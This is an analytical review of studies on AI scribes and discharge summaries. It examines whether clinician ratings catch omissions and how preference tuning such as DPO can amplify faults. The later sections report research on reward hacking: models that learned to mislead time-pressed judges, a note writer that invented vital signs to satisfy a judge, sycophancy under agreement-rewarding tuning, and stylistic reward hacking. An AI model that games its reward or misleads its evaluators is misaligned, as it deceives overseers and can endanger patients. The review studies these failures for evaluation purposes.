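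The differences in overall quality, hallucinations and harm per error could be due to chance. Reviewers showed no significant preference for either version, and both harm scores for whole narratives are below 1, the grade for mild distress or inconvenience. The reviewers also noticed the missing content, since every group of them, including the doctors who receive such summaries, found the AI narratives less comprehensive.

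Twice as many omissions made no detectable difference to which version the reviewers preferred, apparently because concision and coherence made up for them. This should worry anyone who defends preference as a target, since a vendor who tuned on these overall preferences alone would have little reason to restore the missing facts. Omissions accounted for five of the six AI errors that could have caused permanent harm or worse, and for all five such errors by physicians.

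How AI summaries compare with physicians' can depend on what raters are asked. In a Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them. The AI summaries scored half a point lower on completeness and half a point higher on conciseness, and the median total was 14 out of 15 for both. But when the clinicians were asked whether they trusted each summary, both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI's. A system that maximized the total score could have given up completeness for brevity without lowering that score.

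The study closest to ordinary practice is a Stanford pilot of a tool called MedAgentBrief, published in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. Every morning for ten weeks in 2025, the tool emailed 11 hospitalists a new draft summary for each of their patients. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that the doctors were free to ignore the drafts. They used the text in 57% of 384 discharges.

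The doctors also gave feedback on 100 unedited drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged 88 drafts harmless and 11 capable of mild harm, which they mostly considered unlikely. They thought one draft was likely to cause moderate harm. It recorded that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the treatment course was complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent an unrelated problem. Independent reviewers later decided that this draft posed no risk. Drafts could also include something the doctor might have missed. One highlighted a patient's anemia, which had not been central to the hospital stay but the primary care team needed to know about.

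This is encouraging, but the 100 drafts were not a random sample. Doctors gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used and only 7% of those they didn't, so the pilot shows little about the drafts they rejected. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes an independent review of only the one draft that a doctor had flagged for moderate harm. A draft with an omission that the doctor overlooked would be among those rated harmless. The pilot also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the doctors' own summaries would have been better or worse.

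The doctors believed they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but the system's logs showed about three at best. Burnout scores still fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the researchers think this is because checking a draft feels easier than writing one. That relief is real, but it means a clinician's opinion of a tool can reflect how the work feels more than what the tool accomplished. MedAgentBrief is also a poor test of preference tuning, because *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* introduced it together with a method for improving such systems by checking their facts.

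### The note a tired clinician would write

AI drafts should be compared with the notes clinicians actually write, which aren't perfect. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research in which conventional discharge reports were often incomplete or late.

Fox and colleagues had a language model compare 98 reference notes, which researchers use as answer keys when they evaluate scribes, with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57, a set of mock British consultations, and 7.1 in ACI-Bench, a set of simulated American ones. Of the 886 material discrepancies, 495 were missing facts and 93 were certainty shifts, such as turning "i think you've got a little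 contusion" into a definite diagnosis. Both faults in the smooth note about the cough and fever are therefore common even in notes that no vendor tuned to clinician preference.

The audit is less damning of clinicians than it sounds. A single model did the checking, under a strict standard, and the PriMock57 notes are brief by design. According to Van Veen and colleagues, a model drafted the ACI-Bench notes, and medical scribes and physicians then corrected them. Those 45 notes are therefore better evidence of what people leave uncorrected in a model's draft than of what they write themselves. The result also depends heavily on the standard used. In Fox and colleagues' audit of commercial scribes, a change of standard raised the share of notes with something to report from 27.8% to 96.5%. Comparing the 100% for reference notes with a figure from a more lenient audit of AI notes would therefore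 not show that the AI notes are better.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* by reviewing both kinds of note in the same way. The study comes from Suki, which sells the scribe it tested. Physicians and the scribe each wrote notes from recordings of 97 real visits, and two clinicians from the relevant specialty rated each pair without knowing which was which. The raters found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that human-written notes also did better in a comparison with 11 scribes on five standardized cases.

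One in five human notes is a high rate for writers who could replay the recording, but these physicians had never met the patients, and a single physician wrote all the notes for each specialty. A doctor writing after a real visit remembers more of it but has less time, so the rate in ordinary practice could be lower or higher.

Palm and colleagues' reviewers preferred the AI notes overall, by 47% to 39%, even though they rated them less accurate and could check them against the recordings and transcripts. This counts against treating preference as a stand-in for fidelity. It also counts against the critics' view that reviewers reward smooth, short notes, because these reviewers rated the AI notes much less succinct than the physicians' (3.72 against 4.40 out of 5) and more thorough (4.22 against 3.80). Preferences also varied widely among reviewers. The two cardiology reviewers preferred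 the AI note in 70% and 50% of cases, and the two in obstetrics and gynecology in 6% and 29%, though differences between the physicians who wrote the notes may explain much of this. A vendor that pools these preferences is tuning toward a compromise that may suit neither specialty.

### Why a flawed baseline doesn't clear preference tuning

In several of these studies, the same kind of reader judged both a summary's quality and its potential for harm. The hospitalists in the San Francisco study did both, and the Stanford doctors rated drafts about their own patients. If clinicians tend to overlook a certain kind of omission when comparing drafts, they may also overlook it when scoring harm, so a low harm score is only partly independent evidence. Access to the full source helps reviewers catch omissions, as the San Francisco hospitalists' long list shows. But even a careful reviewer has to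 imagine what a later doctor would do without the missing fact. A stronger test would be to give that doctor only the summary and see whether they order the right scan or stop the right drug.

A comparison with human notes also does not measure the effect of tuning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors' own notes omit three important facts on average, an untuned AI omits one, and the same AI after preference tuning omits two. The hospital is right to adopt the tuned system if it is the only one available, even though tuning has doubled the AI's omissions. To detect this, researchers would have to check the system's summaries against the source both before and after tuning. None of the comparisons described here did that. Van Veen and colleagues adapted their model with examples of human summaries, Williams and colleagues prompted a general-purpose one, and Palm and colleagues tested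 a single finished product.

The weaknesses of human notes count against preference as a target. If clinicians leave out important facts and state tentative diagnoses as certain in their own writing, they may not object to the same faults in a draft.

When an AI writes the draft, a tired clinician still has to check it. The fair comparison is therefore between the note a doctor signs after editing an AI draft and the note the same doctor would have written alone. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians changed less of the AI drafts than of human ones (31.5% against 44.8%), which could reflect better drafts or errors that the editors missed. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that some hallucinations remained after editing. They warn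 that AI drafts could lead doctors to make more documentation errors than they do now.

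## Do clinicians' ratings register missing facts?

Researchers who ask clinicians to grade clinical notes often use the PDQI-9 (Physician Documentation Quality Instrument) or a modified version. The scale is older than AI scribes. *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (Stetson, Bakken and colleagues, 2012) tested it by having 31 physicians grade admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries.

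A rater gives the note one to five points for each of nine qualities: up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent. Two of these directly concern fidelity, though none is specific to shifts in certainty. A hallucination should lower the score for "accurate", which means that the note is true and free of incorrect information. An omission should lower the score for "thorough", which means that the note is complete and documents every issue of importance to the patient.

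Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, adapted the scale to AI summaries of multiple notes. The team included staff of Epic, the health records supplier. Their version, the PDSQI-9, keeps "accurate" and "thorough", drops "up-to-date" and "internally consistent", and adds items for citations to the source notes and for stigmatizing language.

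Most studies then add up or average the item scores, so a gain on one item can hide a loss on another. In Croxford and colleagues' data, the scores for organization, succinctness, usefulness and citations tended to rise and fall together, while accuracy and thoroughness each varied largely independently. A summary's organization score therefore did little to predict its scores for accuracy or thoroughness.

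### A higher total with lower accuracy

An Australian hospital trial shows how this can happen. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) ran a scribe silently in five outpatient clinics while the doctors wrote their own notes as usual. A senior clinician on the project team graded 18 pairs of notes on eight of the PDQI-9's qualities. The clinician had a transcript of each consultation.

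| Average score (1 to 5) | Clinician's note | AI note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.83 | 4.67 | −0.17 |
| Thorough | 3.94 | 4.56 | +0.61 |
| Useful | 4.33 | 4.61 | +0.28 |
| Organized | 3.89 | 4.67 | +0.78 |
| Comprehensible | 4.33 | 4.56 | +0.22 |
| Succinct | 4.17 | 4.61 | +0.44 |
| Synthesized | 4.28 | 4.50 | +0.22 |
| Internally consistent | 4.78 | 4.89 | +0.11 |
| **Total (out of 40)** | **34.56** | **37.06** | **+2.50** |

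The AI notes won by 2.5 points despite scoring lower on one item, accuracy. But the sample is far too small to show that they were less accurate. Over 18 notes, the difference of 0.17 points per note adds up to three points, which the reviewer could have produced by marking three AI notes down by one point each. The AI notes' advantage in thoroughness was larger, at 11 points in total, but it also depends on one person's judgment.

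The reviewer could also judge whether a note was "thorough" only against the transcript, and doctors in the trial said they don't say everything aloud. One explained that patients hear only the general outline of a scan result, while their family doctor would want the precise terms. A note can therefore match the transcript perfectly and still lack those terms.

The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare* reports a study in which notes written by ChatGPT averaged 35.9 on the PDQI-9, against 31.6 for dictated notes and 30.4 for typed ones. That is close to the review's benchmark of 36.6 for a good note, yet four of the 11 ChatGPT notes contained fictitious elements. Scores do seem to fall when notes contain many errors. In another study in the review, ChatGPT's notes had 23.6 errors per case, 86% of them omissions, and averaged only 29.7.

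### How well raters agree

If a score depends more on the rater than on the note, it can't reveal much about missing facts. Walker and colleagues (2017) tested the PDQI-9 on 220 emergency department notes, half of them written with the help of human scribes. Two staff members graded each note, and their total scores barely correlated (0.07). Fox and colleagues cite this result as a reason to be wary of the scale in scribe research.

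Walker's raters had no training, spent two to four minutes on each note and saw only the note itself. One of them gave every note a four for accuracy, because accuracy was impossible to judge without having been at the consultation. When asked directly whether each note contained errors or omissions, the raters agreed on 55% of notes, barely more than they would have by chance.

Croxford and colleagues trained their seven physician raters and gave them the source notes. The raters completed 779 evaluations, and the reported reliability was much better, with an intraclass correlation of 0.867. However, that figure is for the average of several raters' scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how far individual raters agree (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.575 overall. It was lower for accuracy (0.394) and thoroughness (0.421) than for succinctness (0.663).

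Part of the low agreement on accuracy may be statistical, because at least half the accuracy scores were a perfect five, which left little variation to measure. That doesn't explain the low agreement on thoroughness, where scores were well spread. Raters also disagreed more about thoroughness as the source notes got longer. If ratings in ordinary use follow the same pattern, they give a vendor a clearer signal about whether a summary is short than about whether it is complete.

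The PDSQI-9 did separate good summaries from bad ones, but the test was easy because the good ones came from GPT-4o with careful instructions and the bad ones from smaller models told to make mistakes. Two candidate versions of a commercial scribe would differ much less.

Some reports of high agreement can hide large differences between raters. Palm and colleagues had reviewers compare a scribe's notes with physicians' notes, and measured agreement with a statistic called RWG, counting anything above 0.7 as high. RWG is 1 minus the ratio of the variance between raters to the variance of random answers, which is 2 on a five-point scale. Two raters who always differ by a full point have a variance of 0.5, so their RWG is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. That counts as high agreement, even though a full point is much larger than the 0.15-point difference in accuracy between the two kinds of note.

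Palm and colleagues' reviewers preferred the AI notes more often but gave the physicians' notes a slightly higher average score, 4.25 against 4.20. A vendor comparing the two would have picked a different winner depending on whether it used preferences or average scores.

### Ratings compared with other measures

*Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026) compared the content of 1,446 notes with the one-to-five ratings clinicians had given them in ordinary use. The researchers work for Suki, the scribe vendor. LLM judges that couldn't see the ratings checked whether each fact from the consultation was in the note, whether the transcript supported each sentence, and whether the note had other faults, such as text in the wrong section.

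Notes with more faults got lower ratings on average, but the correlation was only −0.15, which would explain about 2% of the variation in ratings. Notes with the top rating still omitted about 21% of the facts, and about 6% of their sentences were unsupported. When a clinician complained of omissions in a comment, the judges did not find more omissions in that note than in others.

The weak correlation could reflect the judges' mistakes as well as the clinicians'. On 40 public reference notes, only 56% of the omissions the judge flagged matched ones clinicians had marked in a first pass. The ratings were also voluntary and came from a single site. Still, only a very inaccurate judge could make a strong relationship look this weak, so a top rating is poor evidence that a particular note is complete.

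*DistillNote* (Boll, Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries by what a model could still predict from them. The researchers shortened hospital admission notes in three ways and trained models to tell from each version whether the patient had heart failure. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it.

| Version | Average length (words) | Average AUROC |
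|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.939 |
| One-step summary | 262 | 0.927 |
| Structured summary | 195 | 0.921 |
| Distilled summary | 87 | 0.900 |

Two clinicians also compared summaries of 18 notes. They could see the original notes but didn't know which method had produced each summary. They preferred the longest kind to the shortest in nine of 12 comparisons, both for relevance and for helping with decisions. They therefore tended to prefer the summaries that retained more information, although random choices would favor the longest kind at least nine times out of 12 about 7% of the time.

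The shortest summaries were rated the most factually accurate, even though they had lost the most information. This makes sense, because a shorter text makes fewer statements that could be wrong. A vendor that tuned a summarizer on accuracy ratings alone could therefore reward omissions. Predicting heart failure is also a narrow test, because deleting a penicillin allergy from every summary would hardly change the AUROC.

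Ratings also depend on who the reader is. Han, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, had GPT-4o mini summarize the notes of 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit. Parents of other heart patients scored the summaries between 3.25 and 3.36 out of 4 for helpfulness. Cardiologists scored them 2.97 for helpfulness to a family and 3.04 for completeness. Both groups had the original note, but only the cardiologists scored completeness. The parents may have been right that the summaries would help them, but their scores don't show whether anything important was missing. The same could be true of a busy doctor's rating of a summary from another specialty.

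The concern that a single score hides factual errors predates most of this research. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers rate the overall quality of general AI texts, including news summaries, while a separate group marked specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the source text did.

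In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked some of the texts themselves. The crowdworkers missed more errors in the assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, though they contained fewer. The crowdworkers were not clinicians, and the models are now old. The list of ten error types also had no entry for omissions, so the study did not measure how much a missing fact would have lowered a text's ratings.

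### Rating with the source in view

None of these studies compared clinicians who rated with the source to clinicians who rated without it, so nobody has directly measured how much the source helps. But having the source clearly makes some errors detectable. According to an AI summary in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's control was worsening. Nothing in the summary gave a reason to doubt this, but a rater who had the full record saw that the doctor had increased the drug because the patient was tolerating it, and that the repeat blood test hadn't happened yet.

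But clinicians who have the source may not check the summary against it. The less experienced physicians in Croxford and colleagues' study took a median of 11 minutes per evaluation. The source notes ran to about 3,000 words and the summary to about 330, so reading both once at 300 words a minute would take about 11 minutes. The clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study, who had to mark missing facts, spent about eight seconds on every sentence of the source. Those three clinicians also co-wrote the paper and were presumably more motivated than most raters, yet they found only about half the omissions unaided.

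A list of facts to check seems to help more. Gupta and colleagues gave three clinicians the 40 public notes with their transcripts and a list of the facts in each consultation. The clinicians marked 334 facts as wrongly missing. A later review of their disagreements with the LLM judge raised that total only to 368, but raised the count of hallucinations from 44 to 102. With the list, then, the clinicians missed a smaller share of the omissions than of the hallucinations. Similar lists have also helped LLM judges. The person who settled the disagreements could see the judge's output, which may have inflated both revised totals.

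Asking raters more specific questions is an easier improvement. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), raters scored whether each section of a note contained all the clinically relevant information from the dialogue, and scored its accuracy separately. The lowest completeness score meant "many clinically significant omissions". In the pilot *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reported directly whether a draft had accidental omissions. Such questions can reveal omissions that a star rating would hide. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the Dutch study in which both kinds of summary had the same median total score, 6.8% of summaries had low completeness scores, and their problem was omission rather than fabrication.

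### Whether clinicians prefer shorter notes

The evidence on note length is mixed, although the critics' argument often assumes that clinicians like short notes. In Duggan, Gervase and colleagues' *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* (2025), 46 clinicians used Microsoft's DAX Copilot for five weeks, and the total length of their notes rose by 20.6%, or 15.5% after adjustment for workload and other factors. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports a later study with the same pattern.

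*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) describes a study of 8,740 emergency visits in which notes written with DAX Copilot were also shorter than the others. Doctors chose the scribe for 976 visits, mostly for less serious cases, which probably need less documentation anyway. Neither study shows what clinicians prefer, because they didn't choose between a long and a short draft of the same note.

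Some clinicians find the notes too long, and others find them too short. One clinician in Duggan and colleagues' study found the patient histories "still quite wordy", while another complained that the scribe cut some long conversations to one or two sentences. On average, the clinicians in that study felt much more able than before to record as much detail as they wanted. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, psychologists rated the notes lower for succinctness than physicians did, perhaps because concise notes lose the personal context that psychologists need.

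Clinicians often ask for more content in their feedback. Zhou and colleagues derived a checklist from users' comments, and many of its questions are about whether the note gives the reasons for a diagnosis, the details of treatment or a date for follow-up. In 109 pairs of notes that experts had compared, the preferred note tended to satisfy more of the checklist. The ten headache specialists in Lozano, Ihara and colleagues' *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) valued details such as drug doses, though they were judging summaries of research, not patients' records.

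Preference tuning could therefore make notes longer, at least in some specialties. That weakens the prediction that it will remove facts, but longer notes are not necessarily more faithful. The ChatGPT notes with fictitious elements were longer and more detailed than the typed and dictated ones, and Palm and colleagues' AI notes were more thorough but had more hallucinations.

### How small a loss ratings can detect

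Ratings are best at detecting faults that are common, visible in the text and annoying to whoever has to fix them. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), physicians reported invented diagnoses, examinations and medications, as well as incorrect immunization records. A doctor who knows the patient can notice all of these in the text.

A rare omission is much harder to detect. Suppose an update to a scribe causes it to drop an important fact from one additional note in 20, and each omission lowers the note's thoroughness score by a full point. The average score falls by 0.05. If scores typically vary by about one point, a vendor would need roughly 6,300 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the vendor instead counted the notes with an important omission, and the share rose from 10% to 15%, about 700 notes per version would be enough, provided that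 the checkers found the omissions.

A large vendor can easily collect 6,300 ratings, so noise alone is a solvable problem. But that number is enough only if raters notice every missing fact. If they notice half, the vendor needs about 25,000 ratings per version, and if they notice none, it can't detect the loss with any number of ratings.

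## Does training on preferences change what a summary contains?

A developer can act on ratings by releasing the version that clinicians liked better. Preference training goes further by changing the model so that it writes more of what raters chose. Because of how this training works mathematically, a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

### From pairs of drafts to a changed model

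Training uses pairs of drafts. A developer generates two drafts from one source and records which one a rater preferred. Pairs could also come from routine use, if a vendor treats a doctor's edited version as preferred to the original or counts an unedited draft as approved. Either way, the data shows which draft was preferred but not why.

The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into scores. It gives each draft a reward and assumes that a rater's choice depends only on the gap *g* between the two rewards:

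> chance that the higher-scoring draft wins = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*g*))

If two drafts have the same score, each has an even chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring draft has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. The developer trains a reward model so that its scores fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The model can then score drafts that nobody has rated, though its scores may also reflect preferences that raters don't share, such as a dislike of hedging.

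Next, the developer trains the summarizer to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

> average reward − *β* × (distance from the starting model)

The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely a draft is under the tuned model than under the starting model, averaged over the tuned model's drafts. Without the penalty, the summarizer could drift toward any odd text that happened to score well. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the best possible solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each draft by *e*^(reward/*β*), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

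Suppose the model can write only the smooth note or the complete note about the cough and fever. The smooth note earns a reward 1 higher, and the penalty weight *β* is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of the smooth note by *e*^(1/0.5), or *e*², which is about 7.4. A model that wrote each note half the time before training would write the smooth one about 88% of the time afterward.

The raters were less one-sided than that. A reward gap of 1 means that they chose the smooth note 73% of the time, so the tuned model favors it more consistently than they did. A smaller penalty weight exaggerates their preference further:

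| Raters who choose the smooth note | Reward gap | Tuned model writes it, *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 73% | 1.00 | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |

The default *β* in one widely used training library is 0.1, and at that setting a 55-to-45 preference is enough to produce the 88-to-12 split. If raters preferred the complete note by the same margin, the model would write that note 88% of the time. These figures describe the ideal solution for a choice between two notes. Real training usually stops well short of that solution, and a real model chooses among countless drafts. The result also depends on how often the model wrote each note before training. At *β* = 0.5 and a gap of 1, a model that initially wrote the smooth note 1% of the time would still write it only 7% of the time after training.

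Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO). It relies on the same solution, rearranged. If tuning multiplies a draft's probability by *e*^(reward/*β*) and rescales, then the draft's reward must equal *β* times the logarithm of how much its probability has changed, plus a term that is the same for every draft of that source. That term cancels when two drafts are compared. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for each pair, which training tries to make small:

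> loss = −log σ(*β* × [log(*p*(W)/*p*₀(W)) − log(*p*(L)/*p*₀(L))])

Here W is the preferred draft and L is the rejected one. A draft's probability is *p* under the model in training and *p*₀ under the starting model, and σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Before training, *p* equals *p*₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Once the odds of the smooth note have risen 7.4-fold, the bracket is 2. With *β* = 0.5, σ(0.5 × 2) is 0.73, which matches the raters' percentage, and the loss is 0.31.

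With many raters, the 27% who chose the complete note keep the gap from widening past that point. If only one person judged each pair, nothing within the pair limits the gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

A draft's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the rater rejects the complete note because it is too long, training lowers the probability of the whole note, which can make the line about penicillin less likely even if the rater was glad to see it.

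### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimization means continuing to raise a model's score after the quality it should predict has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As they optimized more against a learned reward model, the true reward first rose and then fell. Wen and colleagues found a related problem with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Preference training made models better at convincing people with little time that their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. The study used reading comprehension and programming tasks, and its models are now old.

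Dandapanthula and colleagues, several of whom work or interned at Abridge, have since produced over-optimization in visit notes. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote notes from the simulated consultations in ACI-Bench, and an LLM judge scored them for completeness. The judge's instructions gave credit for documented vital signs, so a note could score higher by including a plausible blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded how acceptable each note was, and its grades served as the reference.

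The researchers tried to fix the judge before training by giving another model eight notes with both sets of scores and having it rewrite the judge's instructions. This failed when the eight notes were a sample of the starting model's ordinary output. Over 128 training updates, the completeness score rose, but the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs also rose, from 1.6% to 19.8%, about a 15-fold increase in the odds. The reference grade fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1.

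The repair probably failed because the fault was rare beforehand. Only 1.6% of notes had three or more invented vital signs, so a sample of eight had about a 12% chance of including at least one. The researchers got better results when they worked out what the model would write if trained against the unrepaired judge, then sampled eight of those notes with extra weight on unusual ones. After this repair, training still raised the completeness score, but only 1.0% of notes had three or more invented vital signs, and the reference grade was 0.658.

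No clinician rated these notes, and the fault was hallucination, not omission. But a vendor runs the same risk if it checks its raters' judgment only on drafts from the current version, because tuning can turn a fault that was rare in those drafts into a common one. The experiment also suggests that trying to fix omissions just by rewarding completeness is risky.

The same team tested sycophancy in a setting simple enough to apply the formula exactly. A model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. Before tuning, it was wrong 3.1% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.25 and a judge that rewarded agreement, the ideal tuned model was wrong 37.7% of the time.

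### Learning the style instead of the content

A rater may prefer a draft because of a single phrase, but DPO applies that preference to the whole text. In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences for models that answer questions about medical images and write chest X-ray reports. Because expert judgments are expensive, developers of such models often use an existing reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Reference answers tend to be shorter and more structured, so a model can learn to distinguish preferred from rejected responses by their style, and copy that style without getting the medical content right. The researchers call this stylistic reward hacking.

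On open-ended questions from SLAKE, a standard set of questions about medical images, the untuned model was right 47.5% of the time. After DPO on answer pairs that could differ in style as well as content, accuracy was 47.8%. The researchers then made pairs by changing only the clinically decisive words in the model's own answers, and DPO on these pairs raised accuracy to 55.4%. On VQA-RAD, which has shorter answers, neither kind of pair improved the open-ended answers, but pairs in which both answers followed the short style of the reference answers did.

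The researchers also had three tuned models score the same correct X-ray reports, and noted for each report which model's training had most raised the probability of the medical words. By chance, each model would come first in a third of the reports. The DPO model came first in 14%, and the researchers' own model, which was rewarded only for the edited clinical phrases, came first in 59%.

Asking clinicians to choose between two complete drafts of a visit note has the same weakness as using reference answers for X-ray reports, although the tasks and the sources of the preferences differ. If the preferred drafts are usually tidier, the model can learn to write tidier notes, whatever the raters cared about. Pairs that differ in only one fact, such as the same note with and without the patient's penicillin allergy, would give it much less opportunity to learn this.

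Whether training encourages omissions also depends on how it scores them. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings from a chest X-ray (*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*). The model earned a reward when a second model, which saw only the checklist, correctly judged a sentence from a report. During training, software entered every unmentioned finding as absent, so the model lost no reward by leaving out a normal finding.

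Before training, the model listed an average of 10.4 findings. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced averages of 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9. Leaving omissions unpenalized therefore did not consistently make the model briefer, but one of the three runs made it much less complete. A developer who ran the training once would not have known which result to expect.

Models varied even more in whether they took an unmentioned finding to be absent. Vosoughi and colleagues gave eight models checklists that did not mention a finding, along with statements that the finding was absent. These statements matched the image labels. One model accepted them 1% of the time and another 97%.

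### Note writers tuned on preferences

LLaMA-Clinic is an early public example of a note writer tuned on physicians' choices. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*. They trained LLaMA-2, a small and now old model, on hospital discharge summaries, then on example notes, then on pairs of notes in which the preferred one came from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The model then drafted notes for 147 consultations, and the researchers ran two rounds of DPO on physicians' preferences among the drafts. Two of the three physicians who reviewed the drafts noticed fewer hallucinations after the first round.

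Three physicians then rated notes for 40 other consultations without knowing whether LLaMA-Clinic, Gemini or a physician had written them. In 90.4% of the individual evaluations, LLaMA-Clinic's notes were at least acceptable on completeness, accuracy and readiness for real use. Their median length was 128 words, against 118 for the physicians' notes, a difference that could be due to chance. So tuning on physicians' choices did not produce unusually short notes. But the blinded study did not include the model as it was before this tuning, so it cannot show what the physicians' choices added or removed.

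*Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares a model before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). The model rewrites informal nursing notes from intensive care in a clear, professional format. In the training pairs, the preferred text was GPT output that experts had verified, and the rejected text was either the untuned model's version or the original note. After DPO, experts' average rating for completeness rose from 62.8 to 77.3 out of 100, and for accuracy from 65.2 to 79.6. This is the most direct evidence here against the idea that preference tuning removes content from notes.

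The evidence on completeness is weaker than it looks, because the experts rated completeness instead of counting omissions. In the paper's worked example, the original note scored 58 for completeness, lower than either AI version. A rewrite cannot retain more of the original than the original contains, so the score must partly reflect something else, perhaps presentation.

The same example contains errors that may not show up in the ratings. The nurse recorded that staff lowered two ventilator pressures, PEEP to 7.5 and inspiratory pressure to 22. The tuned model's version omits PEEP and gives the inspiratory pressure as 7.5. It also describes the oxygen concentration as falling "from 60% to 50%", although the original note gives only the 50%. The untuned model also confused the pressures, but it didn't invent any starting values in its version of this note.

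*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a third before-and-after comparison, using models trained to condense discharge notes into two or three sentences. Llama 3 scored 4.11 out of 5 untuned, 4.21 after imitating good examples and 4.34 after DPO. GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results, so the gain mainly shows that the summaries moved closer to the kind GPT-4 rates highly.

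The question raters answer can matter as much as the training method. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), an LLM judge compared two models' summaries of 200 hospital admissions. The judge was almost evenly divided on overall clinical quality, preferring the first model in 86 admissions and the second in 77, with 37 ties. Asked which summary omitted fewer facts that the evidence supported, it chose the first model 98 times and the second 48 times. In 135 admissions the judge gave a clear verdict on both these omissions and supported additions, and in 102 of them the two verdicts favored different models. A developer who trained on one of these two criteria would often reward the summary that lost on the other.

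A brief literature search found no study that tuned a summarizer on clinicians' choices and counted its omissions before and after. The claim that such tuning removes facts from summaries is therefore still an inference from the mathematics and experiments with other kinds of reward.

### Fewer hallucinations, but no count of omissions

The most detailed experiment on how training changes errors in clinical summaries focused on hallucinations. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had models turn the account of a hospital stay into discharge instructions for the patient. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model.

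Their method begins with an ordinary draft. Software flags statements that the source does not support, the model revises them, and the cycle repeats until the software finds nothing more or the cycle reaches a set limit. The revised summary is then labeled as preferred and the original draft as rejected, so no human has to choose between them. The researchers run DPO on these pairs, which teaches the model to write the better version at the first attempt.

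They compared this with plain prompting, with revision alone, and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate text that clinicians wrote. Two clinicians marked the hallucinations in each summary without knowing which version had produced it, then resolved their disagreements. Two clinicians also scored the summaries' quality from 1 to 5.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucinations | Consistency with the source | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
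|---|---|---|---|---|---|
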